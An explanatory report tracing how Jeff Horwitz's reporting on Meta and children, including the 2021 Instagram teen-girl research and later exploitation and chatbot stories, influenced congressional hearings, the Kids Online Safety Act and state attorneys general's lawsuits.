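# Jeff Horwitz's Meta reporting and its influence on child-safety bills and lawsuits

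## What Horwitz reported about Meta and children, 2021 to 2024

Jeff Horwitz is an American technology reporter who covered Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, for The Wall Street Journal and later for Reuters, often using internal company documents. Several of his stories are about children and teenagers. After the best known of these appeared in 2021, Congress held hearings on Instagram's effects on young people, and two senators wrote the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill that would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent specified harms to minors. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and school districts filed their own suits. In March 2026, juries in New Mexico and Los Angeles found against Meta in separate cases over harm to young users, according to Science News Explores' *Did Facebook put Instagram profits ahead of teen safety?*; Meta said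 it would appeal both verdicts.

The stories may partly explain the bills and lawsuits, but officials were asking Meta about children before the 2021 story ran, and the newspaper was only one of several ways they got the documents behind it.

Horwitz worked in financial and investigative reporting before he covered Meta. His earlier employers include the Associated Press, American Banker, Legal Times and two local papers, according to his Pulitzer Prizes biography. His work on the Facebook Files, the Journal's 2021 series on Meta, won a George Polk Award and a Gerald Loeb Award, according to Porchlight Books' *Jeff Horwitz*. In 2026 he shared the Pulitzer Prize for Beat Reporting with Engen Tham, a Reuters correspondent in Shanghai, for stories on Meta's income from scam advertising and on its AI chatbots.

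### How the Facebook Files came about

The source was Frances Haugen, a product manager at Meta. Stelter recounts in *How a LinkedIn message paved the way for 'The Facebook Files'* that in late 2020 Horwitz was sending LinkedIn messages to dozens of employees, hoping one or two would answer. Haugen replied on the day Meta dissolved Civic Integrity, its team for elections and misinformation. They met that December on a hiking trail in Oakland. Haugen said in a media column, published in Deccan Herald as *Inside the big Facebook leak*, that she had "auditioned" Horwitz for a while and liked his coverage of Hindu nationalist violence in India.

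In spring 2021 Haugen learned that she could not keep her job while living in Puerto Rico, which left her a few weeks of access to Meta's internal systems. Horwitz flew out, and she spent the time searching the systems and copying what she found, including material from Instagram teams she had never worked with. *Facebook Whistleblower Frances Haugen and WSJ Reporter Jeff Horwitz Reflect One Year On* (Hendrix, 2022) transcribes a later conversation in which the two discussed this on stage. Horwitz said the Journal's standards barred him from asking for any particular thing, then added, "I was pushing you." Haugen said his questions had shown her "where the hunger was for information". Her main worry was violence in poorer countries, and she told the audience that the disclosures were not about teenage mental health at all. Horwitz's questions therefore probably had some effect on what she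 collected, before any official saw it.

Haugen left Meta in May 2021. Her lawyers at the nonprofit Whistleblower Aid filed eight complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), arguing that Meta misled investors. One of them deals with harm to children. Hendrix (2021) put the complaints online in *Facebook Whistleblower Files Disclosures with SEC*. The SEC may pass such complaints on to state attorneys general (Just Security, *SEC Complaints Fallout from the Facebook Files Part 3*). Congress had the material too. The Wall Street Journal noted in *Facebook's Documents About Instagram and Teens, Published* (2021) that a person seeking whistleblower status had given lawmakers the six documents behind its Instagram story, and CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* credits a congressional source for its copies of the SEC letters.

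The Journal began publishing the series on 13 September 2021. It ran to 14 parts and drew on tens of thousands of documents, according to Harvard Gazette's *Reporter details dark inner workings of Facebook* (2021). Haugen testified to a Senate subcommittee on 5 October, and two days later she offered redacted copies of the documents to a group that grew to include 17 other American news outlets. By the end of that month, a Senate aide or a state investigator could have found the same slide in the Journal, a rival paper, an SEC complaint or Congress's own files.

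### The story on Instagram and teenage girls

*Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021), published on 14 September, is the story that matters most for child-safety law. It reported that Meta's researchers had studied Instagram's effects on young users for three years and repeatedly found it harmful for a sizable share of them, mostly girls. A 2019 slide read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls," and a March 2020 presentation gave the figure as 32%. Top executives had reviewed the research, and staff had cited it in a 2020 presentation to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive.

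Zuckerberg told a congressional hearing in March 2021 that using social apps to connect with people can benefit mental health. In August, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn asked him for the company's research on young people, and Meta sent back six pages that included none of its studies. The contrast between these answers and Meta's internal slides was at least as important to the story as the percentages in the slides.

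Three percentages have circulated ever since: 32% for body image, 17% for eating disorders and 13.5% for suicidal thoughts. Only the body-image figure appears in the Journal's story. The other two come from Haugen's SEC complaint, which CBS News published that October. The complaint used the term "eating issues", which is broader than diagnosed eating disorders.

The 17%, the 13.5% and the "one in three" slide all come from one survey, which Meta's staff presented internally in November 2019. It covered 22,410 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Turkey and the United States, according to Digital Wellbeing's *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms* (2021), a page that reproduces the slides. Meta described the method in notes it added when it released the deck as Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. Respondents, aged 13 to over 65, each answered six randomly chosen yes-or-no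 questions about problems in the past 30 days, on Instagram or off it. Only people who answered yes at least once got follow-up questions about one of those problems, including whether Instagram had made it better, made it worse or had no impact.

The 32% is therefore a share of girls who had already reported a body-image problem. *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* (Raychoudhury, 2021), Meta's reply to the Journal, reported that 22% of those girls said Instagram made them feel better about their bodies and 45.5% said it made no difference. That leaves 32.5% who said it made them feel worse, matching the reported 32%. Fewer than 150 girls across the six countries answered the question, so fewer than 50 gave the answer behind the headline finding. Even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of plus or minus seven or eight percentage points, and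 Meta concedes in its notes that the sample was not random.

To get a figure for all teenage girls on Instagram, one has to multiply the "one in three" by the share who reported a body-image problem. If that share were 40%, for example, the result would be 13% of all girls. That could still be a large number of people, since about 22 million American teenagers opened Instagram each day.

The suicide figure was calculated the same way, from even fewer people. Among girls who said they struggled with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, 38% said Instagram made things better and 49% said it had no impact, according to Raychoudhury. The remaining 13% is the complaint's 13.5%, allowing for rounding. Fewer than 200 people answered the follow-up on suicide and self-injury, and only some of them were teenage girls. New Hampshire Public Radio (2021) attributed the 13.5% to "U.K. teen girls", although Britain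 was not among the six countries. The station probably confused it with a similar number in the Journal's story, which reported that 13% of British and 6% of American teenagers with suicidal thoughts traced them to Instagram.

Those British and American numbers come from another 2019 study, the "Teen Mental Health Deep Dive". It combined focus groups of 40 teenagers in London and Los Angeles with an online survey of 1,221 Americans and 1,282 Britons, according to Fitton, Read and Thompson (2022) in *Understanding Instagram's Deep Dive into Teen Mental Health*; Raychoudhury gives slightly higher totals. Sixteen respondents, less than 1% of those surveyed, said they had suicidal thoughts that started on Instagram. The slide's figures of 6% and 13% exclude everyone who reported no problem and everyone who said none of their problems had begun on Instagram. In its notes on the deck, Facebook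 estimated that the second exclusion alone roughly doubled the percentages.

These figures cannot show what effect Instagram had, because the surveys had no comparison group of teenagers who stayed off the app and relied on respondents to judge the cause of their own distress. Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, said in NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think about teens* (2021) that most teenagers will say their phones harm them if a researcher asks, but that in her own study of 2,100 adolescents those answers had little connection to objective measures of well-being.

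Meta made much the same case. Raychoudhury, its head of research, wrote that some of the work relied on only 40 teenagers and that none of it measured causation. She also pointed out that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, more of the affected girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. The order of the slides gives her some support. The "one in three" slide begins with "But" because the previous slide was headed "Instagram Is More Likely To Make Things Better Than Worse".

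Raychoudhury's reply also has weaknesses. She relied heavily on girls' opinions that Instagram had helped them, which are no stronger as evidence than their opinions that it had harmed them. She faulted the Journal for not making the denominator explicit, but the article described the slide as "summarizing research about teen girls who experience the issues". The article also reported that the effects were manageable for most teenagers and that Meta's researchers had warned of small samples and unclear causes. The headline's phrase "toxic for teen girls" is harder to defend.

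Her post also dealt mainly with the 2019 work. Wells and colleagues described surveys of tens of thousands of people in 2021, some of which matched answers to Meta's records of what users had seen. And a few people can be seriously harmed even if the average harm is small. Rosa Li, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, told Science News Explores that the average teenager is probably fine and that some are plainly vulnerable.

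The 2019 survey is thin evidence about girls' health, so a legislator who wants to show that Instagram harms children needs something better. But the slides reporting it are very good evidence of what Meta's employees believed and told their superiors, because the employees wrote them without expecting them to be published. That makes them very useful to a prosecutor who wants to show that Meta's public statements did not match its private ones.

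### The stories of 2023 and 2024

Horwitz's next major stories on children dealt with sexual exploitation, and most of the evidence came from outside the company. On 7 June 2023 he and Katherine Blunt reported in the Journal that Instagram's search and recommendation systems were connecting buyers and sellers of child sexual abuse material. The story relied on interviews and on tests done with researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory and the University of Massachusetts Amherst. The Stanford team found 405 Instagram accounts that advertised sexual material and appeared to belong to the minors shown in it. When test accounts viewed a single account in the network, Instagram began to recommend others. Meta acknowledged enforcement failures and set up an internal task force.

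On 27 November 2023 the same two reporters published the results of the Journal's own tests. They had opened accounts that followed only young gymnasts, cheerleaders and other child and teenage influencers, to see what Reels, Instagram's short-video feed, would serve to an adult with those interests. It served sexualised footage of children mixed with adult sexual videos, with advertisements for well-known brands between them. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection ran similar tests and got similar results. Meta objected that the reporters had manufactured an experience unlike that of ordinary users. The objection is fair as to how common the problem was, but the tests examined what the system would do for a user who behaved like a predator. That month Horwitz also told the story of Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer who then testified in the Senate. The article relied on interviews and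 Béjar's own records.

Horwitz and Blunt relied on internal documents again for their story of 22 February 2024. Meta had given some Instagram accounts a tool for selling subscriptions. Its safety staff found that parents who ran accounts for their young daughters were using the tool to sell extra pictures, often of girls in swimwear or leotards, to a mostly male audience that included men with an open sexual interest in children. Staff recommended that Meta bar such accounts from selling subscriptions or supervise them closely. Meta instead chose to build an automated system to keep suspected paedophiles from subscribing. Because the documents recorded both the warning and Meta's response, this story, like the one from 2021, bears on what Meta knew, which the 2023 tests could not show.

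### Four kinds of link

An official's statement that the reporting was a reason for acting is the most direct evidence of influence available, though politicians also like to cite a newspaper for something they already meant to do. It also matters who credits the reporting. The Journal itself said that its article "prompted" the Senate hearing of 30 September 2021.

Representative Kathy Castor submitted the 2021 Instagram article, along with press releases and academic papers, for an April 2024 House hearing, where it is item 31 in the list of papers (U.S. House of Representatives, 2024). The entry shows that the story was still in use two and a half years later, but it isn't evidence that the story changed anyone's vote.

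The same document may also reach officials without a reporter's help. Investigators can demand papers by subpoena, a legally binding order. Once a lawsuit is under way, each side must give the other relevant documents in a stage called discovery. Courts often keep this material hidden at first, and the public sees the blacked-out passages only after unsealing, when a judge or the parties release them. It can therefore be hard to tell whether a quotation in a complaint came from the Journal, from Haugen or from Meta's own files, as with the "valuable but untapped" document in the states' case.

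Internal documents matter to plaintiffs partly because of Section 230, the US law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. To get around it, plaintiffs sue over how Meta itself designed Instagram, what it knew and what it told the public. Many of the federal suits are now in a multidistrict litigation in Oakland, California, where one judge oversees shared pretrial work for similar cases. A document that Meta hands over there can help many plaintiffs at once.

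The record often shows that one event followed another without showing that the first caused the second. In late September 2021, Meta paused its plan for an Instagram for children under 13. Engadget's *Facebook publishes slides on how Instagram affects teen mental health* attributed the pause to the backlash against the Journal's story, published about two weeks earlier. But state attorneys general had been objecting to the plan since May.

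## Congress: the hearings and the Kids Online Safety Act

The Senate had begun work on children's online safety before the Journal published anything from Haugen's files. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, testified to the Commerce Committee's consumer protection subcommittee on 30 September 2021. Blumenthal, its chair, called the hearing the third in a series meant to help senators draft legislation. He and Blackburn had written to Zuckerberg in August, and he said Haugen first approached his office in September. The reporting therefore can't have prompted the subcommittee to take up the subject, though it may have influenced much of what happened next.

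### The hearings of 2021

Four senators named the Journal in their opening statements at the Davis hearing, which the Senate Commerce Committee published as *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). Blumenthal credited the whistleblower's documents along with "extensive public reporting by the Wall Street Journal and others". Maria Cantwell, the full committee's chair, cited the articles and called for an update to COPPA, the law that requires parental consent before companies collect data from children under 13. Roger Wicker, the committee's senior Republican, asked Davis to respond to the newspaper's findings. Blackburn brought up a newer Journal story about Meta's idea of using playdates to attract children to Messenger Kids.

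The subcommittee also had its own evidence. Blumenthal read from documents the Journal had not published, including an internal review that found "substantial evidence" that Instagram and Facebook worsened body dissatisfaction. His staff had opened an Instagram account posing as a 13-year-old girl and followed a few accounts on extreme dieting. Within a day, he said, Instagram was recommending only accounts that promoted self-injury and eating disorders. He could have held much the same hearing without the Journal's reporting if Haugen had still come to him.

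Davis replied by citing the parts of the 2019 survey that favoured Instagram. Of the girls who had felt sad in the past month, 57% said Instagram made things better and 9% said it made things worse. For loneliness, the figures were 51% and 13%. Her reply seems to have persuaded few senators. At the next hearing, Blackburn said Meta was treating the Journal as if it "did not know how to read these documents".

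Haugen testified on 5 October, and her hearing fills a second volume of the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023). She spent much of her time on engagement-based ranking, in which software orders posts by how likely they are to draw clicks, comments and shares. This promotes posts that provoke strong reactions, which gives users a reason to produce more of them. Haugen said this ranking could quickly lead a teenager from healthy recipes to anorexia content, and that Meta's staff had confirmed this in their own tests.

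Haugen also gave figures on "problematic use", Meta's term for something close to addiction. Meta counted only people who said both that they could not control their use and that it was materially harming their health or schoolwork. Five to six per cent of 14-year-olds met that test, and Haugen thought the true share was far higher. Her main proposal was to give outside researchers full access to Meta's data. She also supported changing Section 230 to make companies responsible for their ranking decisions, but warned that this change and privacy rules would not be enough on their own.

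Senator Amy Klobuchar told Haugen, "I think you are the catalyst for that action." Klobuchar also applied the 13.5% figure on suicidal thoughts to teenage girls in general, and nobody corrected her in the exchange that followed.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who had spent 25 years on toxic-exposure cases and now represents families suing social media companies, later told the Senate Commerce Committee that his career changed after Haugen's testimony that autumn. He also mentioned the leaked documents in the Journal and The Washington Post. At a 2025 Senate hearing with newer Meta whistleblowers, Blackburn described a national movement that had grown up since the first whistleblower testified. Both accounts give Haugen more credit than the Journal, although Horwitz had worked with her for months before anyone in the Senate met her.

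By the time Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified on 8 December, the senators were talking more about remedies. Blumenthal's staff had repeated their test with a new account and got the same result within an hour. Blackburn's staff had signed up as a 15-year-old girl and received a public account, five months after Instagram promised to make such accounts private by default. Mosseri said the company had overlooked accounts created through its website. He proposed an industry body to set standards on age verification, design and parental controls. Companies would have to meet those standards to keep some of their Section 230 protection.

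Blumenthal replied that self-regulation depends on trust, which Meta had lost. He wanted a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. "United Kingdom has imposed it," he said, according to the third volume, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2024). But Britain's duty of care was still in a draft bill, and Parliament did not pass the Online Safety Act until 2023. Britain did already have a children's design code, a set of privacy and design standards for online services, and Blumenthal pressed Mosseri to accept the same protections for American children.

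### Béjar and the technology chiefs

Arturo Béjar testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee, also chaired by Blumenthal, on 7 November 2023, five days after Horwitz's story about him appeared. Senate rules normally require a week's public notice of a hearing, so the subcommittee had probably scheduled this one before the story came out. The article gave the testimony a larger audience but probably did not cause the hearing.

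Béjar's main evidence was a survey of 238,000 Instagram users about specific bad experiences on the app in the previous seven days. He had helped Instagram's staff develop it while he was a consultant there. Among users under 16, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances, and 26% had seen hostility towards someone over race, religion or identity. More than a fifth had felt worse about themselves after seeing other people's posts. Béjar emailed his concerns to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. Meta replied in 2023 that such surveys had led it to add features such as warnings on hurtful comments.

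This survey is better evidence than the 2019 research on teenage girls, because its sample was far larger and its questions were mostly about recent events. The answers still depend on memory and on what each user considers unwanted.

The heads of Meta, TikTok, Snap, X and Discord appeared before the full Judiciary Committee on 31 January 2024. Dick Durbin, its chair, opened by citing the size of the audience as proof of "an idea whose time has come" (Rev transcript, 2024). Many in the audience were parents holding photographs of children who had died, and Josh Hawley pressed Zuckerberg into turning round and apologising to them.

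Ted Cruz took his questions to Zuckerberg almost entirely from Horwitz and Blunt's June 2023 story, which he named, rather than from a whistleblower. He displayed a screen that Instagram had shown to people searching for certain terms. It warned that the results might contain images of child sexual abuse and offered two buttons, "Get resources" and "See results anyway". The Journal had described the screen and both buttons, and Instagram had removed the second button after the reporters asked about it. Zuckerberg answered that directing people towards help often works better than simply blocking a search.

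### Where the bill came from

Senators Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on 16 February 2022. In a press release from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Introduce Comprehensive Kids’ Online Safety Legislation* (2022), they wrote that the bill followed "reporting" and five subcommittee hearings. McKinnon reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Lawmakers Seek Tougher Online Safety Standards for Children* that they cited the Facebook Files that day. Four years later, the sponsors named the newspaper themselves in the background note to another release from Blackburn's office, *Blackburn & Blumenthal Celebrate Commerce Committee Passage of Bipartisan Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The note traces the bill to "reporting by the Wall Street Journal" and the hearings.

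These are explicit credits from the people who wrote the bill, but they describe the order of events more than the reason for the bill. Sen. Richard Blumenthal gave a fuller account on the launch call, in remarks his office published as *Blumenthal Discusses Sweeping Bill to Improve Kids' Online Safety*. He listed the hearings, the whistleblower's documents, experts, researchers, and messages from parents and children. He also pointed to Europe as proof that such standards were workable. In the press release, he said that families' stories were "motivating my passion".

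Examining the bill's contents is a second way to test the reporting's influence. The table compares the main provisions of the 2022 version with the 2021 disclosures and other likely sources.

| Provision in 2022 | Related disclosure in 2021 | Other likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm from material promoting eating disorders, suicide and self-harm | Research on teenage girls | Senate staff's test accounts; parents' letters |
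| Let minors turn off addictive features | Internal research on problematic use | An earlier bill by Edward Markey and Blumenthal; Britain's design code |
| Let minors opt out of algorithmic recommendations | Haugen's account of ranking | John Thune's Filter Bubble Transparency Act |
| Give researchers data and require yearly audits | Meta's failure to give senators its studies | Earlier calls for transparency |
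| Give parents controls and a channel for reporting harm | Little | Parents whose reports got no answer |
| Prevent sexual exploitation | Little about Instagram | Long-standing work on child abuse online |
| Prevent harm from drugs, gambling and alcohol | None | Drug deaths linked to social media |

The provision on research data is the one most likely to have come from the disclosures, because Meta had withheld its studies from the two senators who wrote the bill. The bill had already covered sexual exploitation for 16 months when the first of the 2023 stories appeared, so those stories cannot be the reason it was included. Markey's and Thune's bills also show that senators already wanted to restrict addictive design and recommendation systems. Blackburn and Blumenthal both co-sponsored Thune's bill.

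British influence is easiest to see in KOSA's duty of care. The first version of the bill required platforms to act in minors' best interests, according to MLex's *US senators introduce bill creating social media duty of care toward minors* (2022). "Best interests of the child" is also the first standard in Britain's design code. The phrase is common in family law, so its use in both doesn't prove that KOSA borrowed from the code, but 5Rights, the British charity that campaigned for the code, endorsed KOSA the day it was introduced.

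Bereaved parents probably did the most to keep the bill alive after 2022, but their influence is hard to separate from Haugen's. Norring (2026), a parent who campaigns over drug sales on Snapchat, made this clear in testimony to the Senate. "For years, we were ignored," Norring said, and the first change Norring mentioned was that a Facebook whistleblower came forward. Haugen's documents had nothing to do with drug dealers on Snapchat, but they seem to have made senators more willing to believe parents who accused any social media company.

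### How the duty of care works

The sponsors have rewritten the duty several times. The version they introduced in May 2025 requires a platform to "exercise reasonable care" when it creates and implements any design feature, to prevent and mitigate listed harms to minors (people under 17). Design features include endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications, appearance-altering filters and personalised recommendations.

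The duty applies only if a reasonable person would agree on two things: that the platform could have foreseen the harm, and that the design feature contributed to it. The listed harms are:

- eating disorders, substance use disorders and suicidal behaviour
- depression and anxiety, if a clinician could diagnose them and they are related to compulsive use
- compulsive use itself
- physical violence, and harassment severe enough to affect a major part of a child's life
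- sexual exploitation and abuse
- the sale or use of drugs, tobacco, cannabis, alcohol and gambling
- financial harm from unfair or deceptive practices

A platform would not have to stop minors from deliberately searching for content, or from finding information about how to prevent these harms. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, would enforce the duty of care. State attorneys general could enforce other parts of the bill, such as the default settings and parental controls, but not that duty.

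Under this text, internal documents like those Horwitz obtained would help greatly in showing that a harm was foreseeable, because a company whose own researchers had warned of it could hardly argue otherwise. The documents would help less with the second condition. The FTC would have to show, for instance, that a particular feature contributed to eating disorders, and the 2019 survey would be weak evidence of that.

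### Revisions, votes and objections

Most of the revisions responded to critics who feared censorship. A list of harms replaced the "best interests" wording in 2023. In February 2024 the sponsors tied the duty to design features and stopped state attorneys general from enforcing it, after LGBTQ groups warned that some of them would use it against material for gay and transgender teenagers. Several of the groups then dropped their opposition.

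The Senate passed KOSA by 91 votes to 3 on 30 July 2024, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* (2026). The package also contained COPPA 2.0, Markey's update of the children's privacy law. That bill cleared the Commerce Committee again the following year, according to Axios' *COPPA makes it out of Senate Commerce* (2025). In the House, a committee approved a changed version of KOSA that September, but Republican leaders had doubts about its effect on speech and never held a floor vote. In December, the sponsors added a clause to stop the government from enforcing the duty based on viewpoint. The clause didn't change the leaders' minds, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

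The House eventually wrote its own version. Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on Legislative Solutions to Protect Children and Teens Online* quotes the sponsor, Gus Bilirakis, as saying he had made "precise changes" so that the law would survive in court. His text became part of the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, which is unrelated to Markey's older KIDS Act. The House passed it on 29 June 2026 under a fast-track procedure that requires two-thirds of those voting. The vote was 267 to 117, with 11 more votes in favor than the bill needed.

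The House bill would replace the duty of care with a requirement that platforms have "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" for a shorter list of harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs, gambling and financial deception. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows that eating disorders, depression, anxiety and compulsive use appear only in the Senate's list. The 2021 story on teenage girls was about these harms, so the House dropped the part of KOSA closest to Horwitz's best-known work. It kept a requirement for controls over features that encourage compulsive use.

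Cantwell argued that the House bill would help companies get lawsuits over harm to children dismissed. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reported that Frank Pallone, the Democrat who negotiated the final text, called the bill "a floor, not the ceiling" and said states could still pass stricter laws, including a duty of care. Blumenthal had already declared the House version "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026).

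On 5 August 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee approved KOSA unanimously by voice vote, with the duty of care intact. Blackburn called the House version "toothless". By then she was basing her arguments more on lawsuits than on leaked research. At a hearing transcribed in Tech Policy Press' *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA*, she said that courts can punish past harm but only Congress can prevent more. Cruz, now chair of the committee, said he would seek a vote in the full Senate and keep negotiating with the House. There were no reports of a Senate vote by early December.

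The main objection to the duty of care is still that it would restrict lawful speech. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute said it would let the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Technology trade groups make a similar argument. Senator Edward Markey, who supports most child-safety bills, repeated his fear that officials could use KOSA against LGBTQ young people and said the current FTC had made that fear worse (Markey's office, 2026, *Markey Statement on Commerce Committee Markup of KOSA*).

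Blumenthal answers that KOSA is "kind of a product safety law", comparable to rules on seat belts and air bags. The comparison suits autoplay and late-night notifications well, since a company can switch them off without looking at what anyone has posted. Recommendations are harder to treat this way. A feed that shows a girl hundreds of dieting videos is harmful because of the videos' content, so a platform that wants to avoid liability has to decide which videos are dangerous and may remove too many. The exception for searches reduces this problem but does not solve it.

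Critics also expect the bills to lead to age checks. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, wrote that the House bill would require platforms to work out which users are teenagers, and that they would probably turn to identity documents or facial scans. KOSA's text does not require age verification, as its sponsors point out, but its safeguards apply to users whom a platform knows to be minors. A cautious company may well decide that checking everyone's age is safer than arguing later about what it knew.

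### The chatbot guidelines

Horwitz's reporting for Reuters drew a faster response. On 14 August 2025 he published passages from a Meta document of more than 200 pages on what its AI chatbots could say. The rules allowed the chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. The next day, Hawley announced an investigation in a letter to Zuckerberg that relied on the reported passages. Ten days later, 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies and cited the same rules. Both Hawley and the attorneys general gave the disclosure as a reason for acting, and the timing makes another explanation unlikely.

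The link between the Reuters story and legislation is weaker. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill in October 2025 to ban companion chatbots for minors. On the day it approved KOSA, the Commerce Committee also approved the CHATBOT Act, which would require parental consent for minors' accounts, and Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act, which would limit how long a chatbot can retain what a child tells it. These bills came after the Reuters story, but also after families had sued chatbot companies over their children's suicides. In September 2025, parents told Hawley's subcommittee about those deaths, and Liu reported that bereaved parents also attended the 2026 committee vote. The CHATBOT Act would make companies refer suicidal children to crisis services, a provision that probably owes more to the parents than to Meta's rules on romantic conversation.

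## The state attorneys general: from the 2021 investigation to the 2026 settlement

On 18 November 2021, nine weeks after the Journal's story on teenage girls, a bipartisan group of state attorneys general announced an investigation into Instagram's effects on young people. California, Florida, Kentucky, Massachusetts, Nebraska, New Jersey, Tennessee and Vermont led it. The announcement "follows recent reports" about Meta's internal research, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021). Tennessee and Massachusetts used the same sentence in their press releases. This is the best evidence that the reporting influenced the states, because the officials cited it when they announced the investigation.

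Many of them had objected to Meta's plans for children before the reporting, though. In May 2021, four months before the Facebook Files, 44 attorneys general wrote to Zuckerberg urging him to abandon a version of Instagram for children under 13. They argued that the company had historically failed to protect children on its platforms, according to Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Healey Co-Leads Nationwide Investigation into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021). Tennessee led that letter too. Its attorney general, Herbert Slatery, evidently believed before the reporting that Meta would not police itself, since he said in November that his office's research, "media accounts and even Congressional testimony" had confirmed "our position" on this (Tennessee Attorney General's *AG Slatery Leads Nationwide Investigation Into Instagram’s Impact on Young People* (2021)).

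The reporting probably did more to change what the attorneys general asked for. In May they wanted Meta to drop a product it had not yet launched. By November they were examining whether Meta had broken consumer-protection law with Instagram, and they accused the company of promoting it to children "despite knowing" about the harm. To make that accusation, they needed evidence of what Meta knew, and Haugen's documents supplied some.

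Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, also linked the start of the investigation to those documents when the states sued in 2023, according to LAist's *California Leads Coalition Suing Meta Over Alleged Harms*. Without the newspaper, the states might still have obtained the documents through the SEC, but probably more slowly and with less public pressure to act.

### Two legal theories

On 24 October 2023, 33 states filed the multistate complaint in federal court in northern California. Eight more attorneys general, including those of Massachusetts and Tennessee, sued in their own courts that day, and Florida filed a separate federal suit.

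The states' first theory was that Meta had broken state laws against unfair and deceptive business practices by designing Instagram and Facebook to keep children using them compulsively, while assuring the public that the platforms were safe. To prove deception, a state has to show that Meta misled people about the risks, not that Instagram gave a particular girl an eating disorder. A gap between Meta's private research and its public statements is therefore important evidence, and even a survey as weak as the one from 2019 can help a state's case.

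The second theory relied on COPPA, which applies to services aimed at children under 13 and to other services whose operators know a particular user is under 13. Meta's rules bar these children from Instagram, but the states argued that Meta knew large numbers of them used it anyway and collected their data without parental consent.

Meta said it was disappointed that the attorneys general had sued instead of working with the industry on standards for teenagers' apps. It added it had already introduced more than 30 tools to support teenagers and their families.

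### The "valuable but untapped" document

One quotation in the states' public case clearly came from the Journal's reporting. On 28 September 2021, Wells and Horwitz reported on Meta's efforts to attract preteens and quoted an internal document that called them "a valuable but untapped audience". This was also the story about playdates that Blackburn raised at the Davis hearing two days later.

The phrase appeared again when the states sued Meta. The California Attorney General quoted it in the press release for the multistate complaint and credited the Journal with publishing the document. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *AG Kaul Joins Bipartisan Coalition Filing a Federal Lawsuit Against Meta* (2023) also used it, credited the newspaper and linked to the article.

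The two releases also help explain why the states were still quoting a two-year-old newspaper story. Both offices said that much of the complaint relied on material from their investigation that was still confidential. They then cited public sources, including documents that former employees had disclosed. The Journal's documents were among the few internal papers the offices could quote that day, so the releases probably make the reporting look more important to the lawsuit than it was.

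The quotation is also fairly weak evidence for either theory. A company may lawfully plan products for preteens if it gets parents' consent before collecting the children's data. The document suggests that Meta had a commercial reason to tolerate under-13s on Instagram, but the states still needed Meta's own records to show that it knew they were there.

### What the unsealing added

Some of those records became public a month later, in late November 2023, after Meta agreed to unseal the complaint. The states released all of it except details identifying some employees.

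Associated Press' *Meta deliberately designed its platforms to hook children* (2023) reported the most important new allegation for the COPPA claim, that Meta had received millions of complaints about under-13s on Instagram and disabled only a fraction of the accounts. A complaint about a specific account is much better evidence that Meta knew it had users under 13 than a general interest in preteens, though some of the complaints may have been mistaken or malicious. Meta said the lawsuit misrepresented its work. The company also told CBS News that many children under 13 have no identity document, and that it supported a law requiring app stores to get parents' approval before younger teenagers download apps.

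The Washington State Attorney General published several other examples from the unsealed text, the most striking of which is about filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. Meta consulted 21 independent experts, who warned that the filters could seriously affect both the people who used them and those who saw the pictures. Instagram's head of public policy told Zuckerberg that outside experts were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". Zuckerberg cancelled a meeting about the filters and later vetoed a ban, dismissing the concerns as "paternalistic". A vice president then wrote to him that his decision was not "the right call given the risks".

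One internal document described research linking notifications to inattention and hyperactivity among teenagers. Meta nevertheless planned to use teenagers' "higher tolerance for notifications" to keep them coming back. Its vice president of analytics wrote that "we have abused the notifications channel as a company".

In April 2019 Meta's vice president of research asked Zuckerberg to fund work on well-being, citing growing evidence that Facebook's average effect on people's well-being was "slightly negative". Meta's leaders declined to fund the project. The evidence he cited was about Facebook users in general, so the episode is weak evidence about teenagers on Instagram and better evidence of how the leadership responded to a warning.

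The 2021 story had reported that top executives reviewed the research on teenage girls. The unsealed emails also showed what Zuckerberg decided after receiving a warning and what his own staff thought of the decision. Haugen had mostly copied research and discussions from internal systems open to many employees, but investigators could demand executives' correspondence. That correspondence seems to be their main addition to what the Journal had published.

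The states chose these quotations to help them win, and a fuller set of emails might show better reasons for some of the decisions. But the exchange about filters is hard to explain away, because Meta itself had asked for the experts' advice.

### The rulings and the Oakland trial

Meta argued that Section 230 protected it from much of the case. In October 2024 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who also oversees the MDL, ruled that the law barred some of the states' claims about design features but let the deception and COPPA claims go ahead. Evidence about Meta's knowledge and public statements became more important because the states had lost some of their design claims.

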